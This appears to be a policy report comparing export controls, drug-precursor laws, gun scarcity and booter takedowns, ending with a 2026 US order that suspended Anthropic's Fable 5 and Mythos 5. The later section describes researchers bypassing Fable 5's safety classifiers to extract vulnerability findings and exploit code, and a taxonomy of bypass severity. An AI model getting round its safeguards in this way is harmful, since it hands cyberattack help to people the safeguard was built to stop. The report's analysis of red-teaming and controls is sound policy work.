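A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either requires special equipment. Supplier countries tightened their export rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. States that have got around those rules have mainly done so by enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate a rare form of the metal from the common one.

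A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan then bought equipment from European companies, and many of their products were not yet on any control list. It was enriching uranium by 1978, was probably able to build a weapon by the mid-1980s, and tested several in May 1998. Pakistan had decided to seek a bomb in 1972, so it took somewhat more than ten years to reach a usable capability.

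Khan later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network evaded export controls for well over a decade before Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003, but its customers did not all benefit equally. Iran bought designs and parts in 1987 and announced its first enriched uranium about 19 years later, in 2006. Libya started buying from the network in the 1990s and even obtained a weapon design, but gave up its programme in December 2003 without having produced any significant amount of enriched uranium.

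Much of the difference came from technical expertise. Pakistan had Khan and a large team of engineers who could diagnose faults and replace foreign parts. Libya had few such people and depended on the network to supply a complete plant. Controls may have delayed Iran and Libya by forcing them to rely on expensive middlemen and sometimes faulty parts. But both programmes also had internal troubles and stopped or slowed for political reasons, so their length doesn't show how much delay the controls caused.

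R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that export controls matter less than governments suppose. States do not need the advanced centrifuge designs that Khan stole, because centrifuges from the 1950s can also enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt one at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960 with modest resources. Kemp thinks many developing countries could build such machines. If he is right, most countries lack nuclear weapons because they do not want them, rather than because export controls stopped them.

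Other research is more favourable to controls. Matthew Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that states which received sensitive nuclear help from another government were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons than similar states which did not. This suggests that withholding help makes a difference, though suppliers may have chosen to help the states most likely to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues write that export controls have helped make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare, but they give no estimate of how many programmes the controls slowed.

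Nuclear weapons programmes have become slower. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, counted seven dedicated programmes begun before 1970. All succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of ten begun later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those three took about 17 years on average. The timing fits the tightening of controls in the 1970s, but Hymans mainly blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists and drove out good managers, which resembles the CIA's explanation for Soviet computers. The later programmes also belonged mostly to poorer states with weaker institutions, and that alone might account for much of the difference.

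Kemp's argument can be reconciled with the record of failures. A machine can be simple enough for a small, competent team to build, yet a government may still fail to build it because it cannot assemble or manage such a team. If so, controls on parts would do little to slow a state like Pakistan but might delay a state like Libya for years.

### Satellite signals and satellite sales

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate than the military one, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The accuracy restriction was easy to weaken even before it ended. The US Coast Guard broadcast corrections for ships, which largely cancelled the deliberate error.

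The risk of being cut off had a longer-lasting effect. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing access to GPS led Europe to fund its Galileo system, Russia to revive its GLONASS system and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Galileo best supports their argument, because European countries had been American allies for decades and still did not want to depend on Washington's promises. But there were other motives too. The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellite in 1982, when GPS itself was unfinished, and any large military power would want its own navigation system. Europe also wanted work for its space industry.

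These substitutes took a long time to build. Galileo began initial services in 2016, more than a decade after European governments committed to it, and China completed BeiDou's global network in 2020 after starting the programme in 1994. The United States therefore remained the main supplier for years. During that time, the threat of denial gave it some leverage over other countries but also gave them a reason to end their dependence.

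American controls on satellites had a similar effect in a commercial market. In the 1990s American manufacturers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches of American-built satellites, and Congress feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles. It moved commercial communications satellites to the munitions list from March 1999, so that even sales to close allies required State Department licences. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without controlled American parts, which Chinese rockets could launch. Some of these satellites turned out to contain American parts after all, so replacing American suppliers was harder than the advertising suggested.

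By the industry's count, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from nearly two-thirds in the late 1990s to about two-fifths a decade later. Manufacturers blamed the controls. Sceptics pointed out that the telecommunications slump after 2000 had cut demand, that European companies were becoming stronger anyway, and that a few large contracts could change any country's share in a market with perhaps two dozen orders a year. The rules plausibly lost American firms some sales, but the fall in market share does not show how many. In 2014 the government moved most communications satellites back to the lighter Commerce Department rules but kept the ban on sending them to China. Chinese rockets lost most of their Western customers for several years because of that ban, while China kept developing its own rockets and satellites.

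### Physical goods, know-how and suppliers

How long these controls held depended in large part on whether the item was a physical object, how much unwritten know-how it took to use or reproduce, and how many suppliers had to cooperate.

| Item | Physical? | Unwritten know-how | Suppliers that had to cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and chip factories | Yes | Much, especially for manufacturing | CoCom members and several neutral states | A lag of roughly 5 to 10 years, partly self-inflicted |
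| Precision milling machines | Yes | Less, once installed with software | The few makers of such machines | One illegal sale undid much of the control |
| Centrifuges | Parts are, designs are not | Much | Many engineering firms | Pakistan succeeded, Libya did not |
| GPS signals | No, a service | Little to use, much to replace | One | Rivals and allies built substitutes over many years |
| Communications satellites | Yes | Much | American and European makers | European firms offered alternatives |

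Hendrycks and colleagues propose guarding advanced AI chips, which are physical goods, as governments guard enriched uranium. The comparison works for manufacturing, because making the chips takes a great deal of know-how, and the Soviet experience suggests that a rival cannot learn it by taking a chip apart. Using the chips takes much less know-how, so buyers of smuggled chips can put them to work, as Mueller's customers did with his computers. Kemp's point about old centrifuges may also apply, because older chips may be enough for a state that wants only a fixed capability.

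Chip controls also depend on several countries that make chips or the machines that produce them. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States, acting alone, imposed controls on China. This is close to what the 1991 panel would have predicted.

Model weights are digital files that contain much of the skill that went into making them. A thief who copies them has a finished model, while one who steals a centrifuge design still has to build the machine. Goodman's distinction between a product and the know-how behind it still matters, because the new owner of a copied model does not learn from it how to make the next one. CoCom never had to ask its main rival to cooperate, but a lasting control on weights would need the cooperation of Chinese companies as well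 as American ones.

Hosted access to an AI model most resembles GPS, since it takes little skill to use and the provider can switch it off. An AI provider can also cut off a single customer, which the operator of a signal broadcast from space cannot do. However, Europe took more than a decade to build its alternative to GPS, while a customer who loses a hosted model can often just open an account with another provider, unless every provider of a similar model refuses that customer.

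## What happened when supplies to criminals were cut

The Soviet Union did not publish what it had failed to buy, so nobody could say how long a refused licence delayed it. Criminal markets are better documented because their customers appear in hospital records, arrest records and attack logs. Police also sometimes cut off a supply so suddenly that researchers can compare the weeks before and after. These studies are the closest thing to causal evidence on whether criminals still get what they want after a supply is cut.

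### Methamphetamine in 1995

Illegal producers make methamphetamine, a stimulant, from ephedrine or the related chemical pseudoephedrine. Both chemicals are used in cold medicines. Only a few companies make them, because production requires a large industrial plant. In mid-1995 the US government cut off suppliers whose ephedrine was reaching illegal laboratories.

In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used data from California to measure what followed. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 per cent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. The price returned to its old level within four months, but purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and drug arrests took up to 18 months to return to nearly their old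 levels. Price alone would therefore have understated how long the shortage lasted, because dealers were still selling a more diluted drug after the price had recovered.

The control reduced methamphetamine use and the medical harm it caused, and felony arrests for the drug halved. Property crime and violent crime, which people often blame on methamphetamine, did not fall substantially.

The estimate depends largely on timing, because there was no comparable market unaffected by the shortage. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, had already checked other records for the same period, with mixed results. Their price series showed no increase in 1995. A four-month spike in California might not show up in quarterly figures, although a tripling of the price is large enough that some increase would be expected. But methamphetamine cases in American emergency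 departments fell by 31 per cent while cases involving other drugs rose by 6 per cent, which suggests a cause specific to methamphetamine. An earlier control, in 1989, looks weaker by the same test, because methamphetamine cases fell by 40 per cent but cases involving other drugs also fell by 25 per cent.

The market changed as it recovered. *Methamphetamine suppression and route of administration* (2008) tracked voluntary treatment admissions in California from 1992 to 2004. Admissions of people who injected, snorted or swallowed the drug fell in 1995 and were still lower nine years later. Admissions of people who smoked it fell by 43 per cent, rebounded in 1996 and kept rising. Possibly, American producers never recovered and Mexican producers, whose product people more often smoked, took their place. If so, the control permanently damaged one group of suppliers but delayed the market as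 a whole by only a year or two.

Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in the blog post *It’s hard to change a market*, attributed the size of the shock to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted that the government could do the same to cocaine or heroin, which have more scattered sources.

### The cold medicine laws

Later controls show what happens when criminals can turn to another source. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of cold medicines that contained ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Shops had to limit how much each customer bought and keep the packets out of reach, and most states made customers show identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, 2013) could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. This design is stronger than that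 of the 1995 study.

The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. Domestic production fell by only about 25 per cent, because most of the laboratories that disappeared were small. The price of the drug, adjusted for quality, did not rise, and the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive did not change. Imports from Mexico increased at about the same time. The laws therefore stopped many people from making methamphetamine at home, which is dangerous and leaves toxic waste, but did not measurably reduce its use.

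Producers had found gaps before. A 1988 federal law covered bulk powder but not tablets. When later laws covered tablets, Congress exempted medicines in blister packs, and producers bought those. Dobkin and colleagues say each federal rule pushed producers towards whatever source it left unregulated.

### Chicago's illegal gun market

The firearms slogan is based on the assumption that outlaws have guns. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) examines how outlaws in Chicago got them. One of the researchers, Sudhir Venkatesh, interviewed several hundred people in two poor South Side neighbourhoods, where the homicide rate was about six times the national average. They included gang members, thieves, prostitutes, 11 brokers who arranged gun sales and 12 of the brokers' suppliers. Chicago had banned most handguns since 1982, so the study covers a long-standing restriction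 rather than a sudden cut.

Guns were expensive and hard to find. Young men outside gangs had paid between $250 and $400, often for cheap makes that sold second-hand on legal websites for $50 to $100. Brokers charged another $30 to $50 per sale, and even they reported that 30 to 40 per cent of attempted deals failed because a supplier had no gun, the two sides could not agree on a meeting place, or the broker suspected the customer was a police officer. Of 17 regular thieves, only one said he could get a gun in less than a week. Ammunition was even scarcer. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same money would have bought 500 in a shop. Buyers commonly waited one to four weeks.

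The people who gave these accounts had reasons to lie, and Venkatesh did not choose them at random. However, surveys of people under arrest are consistent with what they said. Only 21 per cent of those in Chicago had ever owned a gun. Among those who had not but thought they might want one, about 70 per cent expected it to take at least a week to get one, and about 15 per cent thought they could get one in a day. In 21 other cities, where guns were more common, the figures were about 60 and 20 per cent.

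Cook and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the market being both illegal, so nobody could advertise, and small. They estimate that the neighbourhoods saw at most 1,400 gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. With so few traders, buyers struggle to find a seller they trust, which drives more people out of the market and makes the next search harder. Cocaine was just as illegal, but it sold in such volume that anyone could find a dealer on a street corner.

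Gangs could have supplied guns to the same customers, but most chose not to. When police caught a gang member with a gun, they put pressure on the whole gang, and the leaders did not want to endanger their much larger profits from drugs. Instead, the leaders lent guns to members for particular jobs. Some young men told Venkatesh that they had joined or stayed in a gang for access to guns. In the survey of Chicago arrestees, 30 per cent of gang members had owned a gun, compared with 19 per cent of non-members.

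Cook and colleagues think the scarcity had less to do with the handgun ban than with low gun ownership in the city, which predated the ban, and with police who had made seizing guns a priority since the 1950s. They used the share of suicides involving guns as a stand-in for household gun ownership. After the ban, that share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Chicago's county, but by 8.8 points in the surrounding counties, which had no ban. The study refutes the claim that criminals can always get a gun easily, but it gives little evidence that a ban works without enforcement.

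Scarcity also seems to have reduced the use of guns in crime. Adjusted for differences in population and burglary rates, the share of homicides and robberies that involved guns was about six percentage points lower in Chicago's county than in other large counties. This comparison cannot prove that scarcity was the cause, but it is consistent with the interviews, in which one thief said he left his gun unloaded to save bullets for bigger jobs.

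### Police action against sellers of online attacks

The closest parallel to hosted AI is the booter, a criminal website that rents out denial-of-service attacks. For $10 to $20 a month, customers can flood someone else's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. They need almost no skill, and many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of a video game.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) counted attacks using records from decoy computers that attackers had tried to use to amplify their traffic, and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. They modelled the normal growth and seasonal pattern of the decoy records from June 2016 to April 2019 and found five periods when attacks fell well below that pattern. Each period followed a police action or a related event.

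| Event | Fall in attacks | Weeks it lasted | Attacks averted, in weeks of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 | 0.7 |
| Police take down Webstresser, a large booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 | 3.2 |
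| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies the size of each fall by how long it lasted. Reuter and Caulkins recommended this kind of measure for drug controls, because a dramatic drop that lasts a few days may prevent less harm than a modest one that lasts for months. The forum's decision had the largest effect by this measure, although it disabled no attack tool. It removed the place where customers found sellers, so they faced the same obstacle as Chicago's gun buyers.

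The causes of these dips are uncertain. Collier and colleagues looked for dips in attacks first and then for events that could explain them, which makes coincidental matches more likely. Police in a dozen countries arrested 34 people in December 2016, in the middle of the 13 weeks assigned to the forum in the table. The eight weeks after the Mirai sentencing end on the day of the FBI operation, so nobody knows how long the sentencing's effect would have lasted. But differences between countries make the police explanation more convincing. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States, Germany, France and Poland but not in Russia, whose residents had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

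The effects also wore off in two other studies. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which used traffic data from internet providers, found only a temporary reduction after the December 2018 seizures, and one booter soon returned at a new address. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger campaign that began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day. Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but for six weeks at most. In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the seizures had hardly any effect on the number of attacks.

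Booters that returned after the seizures had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than before, even though most had chosen nearly identical addresses. About three-quarters of the visitors to seized sites tried only one of them, so many may not have known where else to go. The total number of attacks still recovered within weeks, which means other sellers or other customers made up the difference.

Police also tried persuasion. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising, levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The American figures provide a comparison that most of the other studies lack. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds, Vu and colleagues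 report, but the effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended. The advertisements did not restrict access to booters, so any effect they had came from people who were easily deterred.

### Closures of drug markets on the dark web

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found similar resilience in online drug markets that hide their location and their users' identities. Their paper, *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017), examines Operation Onymous, in which police closed many such markets in November 2014. Many dealers stopped selling soon afterwards, but prices did not rise, and the effect was limited in time and scope. The remaining dealers evidently had enough stock to serve the customers who moved to them.

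Police have sometimes used that movement to their advantage. When they closed the AlphaBay market, many of its users went to another market, Hansa, without knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring its server. British police borrowed the idea in 2022 and set up fake booters to catch customers of the seized ones. They wanted to identify these customers and also make them distrust the whole market.

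### How long the effects lasted, and for whom

Sudden cuts usually had an effect that faded, lasting from three to 13 weeks for online attacks and up to 18 months for methamphetamine. These figures measure how long whole markets took to recover, so they don't show how long any one person was delayed. A 30 per cent fall in attacks could mean that every customer attacked less or that some gave up completely. The Chicago study is the only one in which researchers asked individuals how long they had to wait, and there the difficulty had lasted for years because the police kept up the pressure.

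The evidence that supply cuts mainly affect people with few connections is less consistent. The evidence for guns is good, since gang members were better armed than other people under arrest. For booters, the best evidence comes from a change in payment methods. After PayPal closed accounts linked to the booter vDOS, only 11 per cent of the customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues summarise. A small inconvenience clearly drove most of these customers away from vDOS, although some may have gone to another booter and vDOS probably stayed profitable.

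The evidence on methamphetamine does not fit so well with Reuter and Caulkins's suggestion that new users suffer more from a shortage because they know fewer dealers and care more about price. Survey estimates of how many people started using the drug showed no dip after any of the controls, while use among people under arrest, who presumably had better connections than most, fell by more than half in 1995. A large enough shock can evidently affect experienced users too. Dobkin and colleagues raise the possibility that smaller shocks mostly affect the least addicted and least criminal users, but their study of the cold medicine laws found no change in either group.

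### Applying the results to AI

A seizure would disrupt an open-weight model even less than a booter. A booter's operator has to register a new address and win back customers, but copies of a model people had already downloaded would keep working. Police could still make such models harder to find or arrest people who sell criminal versions. The HackForums case suggests this might put off inexperienced users for a few months.

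Access to a hosted AI model is easier to control than access to a booter. When the FBI seized a booter's address, the operator still had the software and could reopen elsewhere. A customer whom an AI provider cuts off must get past the same provider again, and the provider can change its checks after every evasion. In that respect a hosted model resembles the concentrated ephedrine supply of 1995. It is also more like ammunition in Chicago than guns, because a criminal has to keep obtaining access instead of buying it once. Continuous enforcement should remain effective longer than a single raid, although evaders also learn. After the second round of seizures, booters typically had a site running two hours after registering a new address, compared with eight hours after the first.

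This advantage disappears if customers can switch to an equivalent model, as methamphetamine users switched to Mexican supplies. The state laws closed a third of the laboratories without changing consumption, and a provider could likewise close thousands of accounts without preventing any attacks. To find out whether the closures prevented attacks, someone would have to measure the attacks, as the booter researchers did.

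None of these studies involved a state, and they are most informative about the low-skilled end of the market. Only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized booters came through a public proxy that would hide the visitor's location, so most visitors took little trouble to avoid detection. Methamphetamine producers are a better guide to organised crime because they had money and a profitable trade to protect. The drug's price returned to normal in four months, which is inconsistent with the claim that determined criminals lose no time but fits the claim that they lose only a few months. A gang that wants an AI model might need less time, since it can switch suppliers without building a laboratory.

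Controls also differ in how much they burden honest users. Booters have few legitimate customers, so taking them offline harms almost nobody else. Frontier models are more like cold medicine, which millions of people buy to treat colds. Reuter and Caulkins warn that the burden on legitimate users may hardly shrink as drug sellers adapt, so a control that is worthwhile in its first year may no longer be worthwhile by its fifth. Americans were still showing identification to buy cold tablets after the illegal trade had moved to Mexico.

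## The June 2026 order and what it cost law-abiding users

The US order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic was as sudden as the police raids on booters and lasted only 18 days, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare before and after. But the evidence is lopsided, because customers who obeyed the order complained in public, while attackers left hardly any record.

### From launch to shutdown and back

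Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like work on a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of vetted partners for defensive work.

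That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the model within 90 minutes.

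The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it took both models offline for all of them by 10 pm.

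The effect on Americans may have been deliberate. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night after realising he would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official's account is right, the government used export law to recall a product from the whole market.

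| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | A set of US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | The same US group, with talks under way about others |

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

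### The dispute over the trigger

Both sides accepted that Amazon had found a bypass, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days of the launch, foreign adversaries could too. The government also ran its own tests. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

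Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing attackers could not get elsewhere. It tested weaker models, and its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

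These tests come from the company with the most to gain from the result. Outside the company, Katie Moussouris, a security specialist on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department, supports the finding. She writes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models would find the same bugs. She was not neutral either, since she had signed the open letter against the order. The government's case is harder to check. Rasser (2026) wrote in late July, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

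The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model behind a filter, so an official could reasonably worry about any hole in the filter, even if nothing dangerous had come through it yet. Anthropic's answer relies on a safety margin around dangerous requests, which it creates by also blocking many that are probably harmless. It classes a bypass as minor if it unlocks only requests in this margin, more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic says Amazon's bypass was minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

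Anthropic also says someone will probably find a universal bypass eventually. That is a good reason for a government to want a fast way to intervene, but it applies to every developer's models and does not explain why this bypass called for a shutdown.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Weeks earlier, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that this damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. Press reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

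Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the motive for the order. Anthropic told him that the White House had not raised the subject in talks about the bypass. But when the Commerce Department withdrew the order, it referred to its evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion, in which a product reaches someone other than its approved user, is a more traditional export-control concern than a faulty filter. The order was a strange remedy for it, though, since Anthropic had already cut off the Korean firm at the government's request.

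### The new safeguards

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Accounts of the government testers' verdict differ. A US official told Axios that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. In that case, CAISI's view would offer little support for the claim that the original safeguards were bad enough to justify a recall.

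Anthropic warned that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The AI training start-up Mercor ran its own tests and reported in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the re-released model solved 54.8 per cent of tasks in a software engineering test, about ten points fewer than in June. Nearly all of the loss came in debugging from software logs, where the score fell from 69.7 to 50.3 per cent. The score for building connections between programs fell by only two points, and a separate test of office work for professional firms showed no real change.

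Fable 5 still led Mercor's software engineering ranking, but its lead over Opus 4.8 had shrunk from roughly 20 points to 9.5. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier. The pattern of losses fits that explanation, but Mercor did not test the model with the classifier turned off. Mercor's tasks are ordinary software work, so the scores do not measure how much security work suffered. Defenders probably lost some of the model's help, though, because diagnosing faults in running systems is a large part of defending them.

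The burden on law-abiding users continued after 30 June. Moussouris compares it to the weak encryption in 1990s browsers and expects other American developers to tighten their filters too, to avoid a similar order. Her comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic can loosen the classifier on its own servers whenever it chooses and says it will refine it.

The benefit is harder to identify because, if Anthropic's tests are correct, an attacker the new classifier blocks can get the same help from Opus 4.8 or a free Chinese model. The classifier would then reduce harm only if it also stopped people from developing the bypass into something worse.

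### What compliant users lost

How much the order hurt a customer depended on the next best model available. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, as did GPT-5.5. Customers who went back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 lost real quality: on Mercor's software engineering test, Fable 5 solved about 65 per cent of tasks and Opus 4.8 about 45 per cent. But they had used Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it.

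For security work, most defenders lost even less. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Anthropic admitted at launch that Fable's safeguards were stricter than ideal, and that security professionals complained that they blocked routine defensive tasks. The open letter mocked those safeguards and also said that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Both statements are true of Fable 5 as a coding tool, but defenders had never had full use of it for finding vulnerabilities.

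Mythos 5 was a more serious loss for the few defenders who had it. Results from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suggest how useful such a model is to them. Within weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its vetted programme, used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one release of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as with the previous model. At the programme's overall rate, a complete two-week halt might have delayed the discovery of thousands of flaws.

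It probably did not stop completely, because the order named only the two new models. Anthropic said access to its other models would not change, so partners who already had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. US organisations on the approved list got Mythos 5 back after 14 days. Foreign partners waited longer, and in early July Axios still could not say when allied countries would have access.

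Foreign staff lost access at once. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals bars most of a laboratory's engineers from its own best models. That conclusion goes too far, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the usual rule on deemed exports does not cover. The figure is therefore an upper limit, but even if far fewer engineers lost access, the loss would disrupt a team trying to repair a model in a hurry.

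Allied governments lost access they had just obtained. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order removed it days later. The paper adds that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes leaves governments with less evidence for handling a shared crisis. The UK's institute, for instance, had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

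Businesses described their losses mostly in general terms. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. This is a litigant's claim about a product that had been available to it for three days, and it could still use Anthropic's older models. The fear of another cut-off may do more harm than the interruption itself. A technology industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) predicted that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it.

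Rozenshtein's doubts about the legal basis for controlling hosted access add to that worry, because customers have no clear rule for predicting when it might happen again. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the administration's approach ad hoc. He pointed out on LinkedIn that the bureau that had stopped Fable and Mythos was also letting high-end AI chips go to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

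### The search for other suppliers

Rivals immediately used the shutdown to promote their own models. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases the market's reply. But leading models take a long time to train, so GLM-5.2 must have been nearly ready when the order came. The order may have affected when Z.ai released the model and how it was advertised, but it is very unlikely to be why Z.ai built it.

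Investors saw some value in the publicity. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30 per cent on the next trading day, according to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. But they had already risen more than 800 per cent since January, and the new model would probably have lifted them even without the publicity.

Usage data need the same caution. On the OpenRouter service, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. In the week of the order, Chinese companies made the four most used models. The order took effect on the Friday evening of that week, so it cannot have caused a rise that began about a year and a half earlier. Price is a better explanation. Gordon reports that a million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. To find any effect of the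 order, researchers would have to compare the trend before and after 12 June among customers who had been paying for the most expensive American models.

Government statements also came quickly. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology sovereignty, called the cut-off another wake-up call. According to RUSI, a group of British companies, including the defence contractor BAE Systems, announced plans for a fully sovereign British frontier model. But by Kerry's count, 46 countries were already funding some 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026, which means many governments had decided to reduce their reliance on foreign AI before June.

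Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance, and he expects similar long-term damage. Since then, European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring data to the United States. But his example also gives reason for scepticism, because Europeans talked in 2013 about replacing American technology and were still trying to reduce their dependence on it 13 years later. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* cites a McKinsey estimate that local AI services can cost 10 to 30 per cent more. Many customers will not pay that much to insure against a repeat of a cut-off that lasted less than three weeks.

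Some customers stayed with American suppliers. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. That would protect it from a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic, but OpenAI is subject to the same export law, and ten days later the company limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Downloading a Chinese model removes the risk of an American cut-off, but it also puts the customer beyond the reach of later American controls. If enough customers switch to such models, the next order will affect fewer people, whether law-abiding or not.

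### Evidence about attackers

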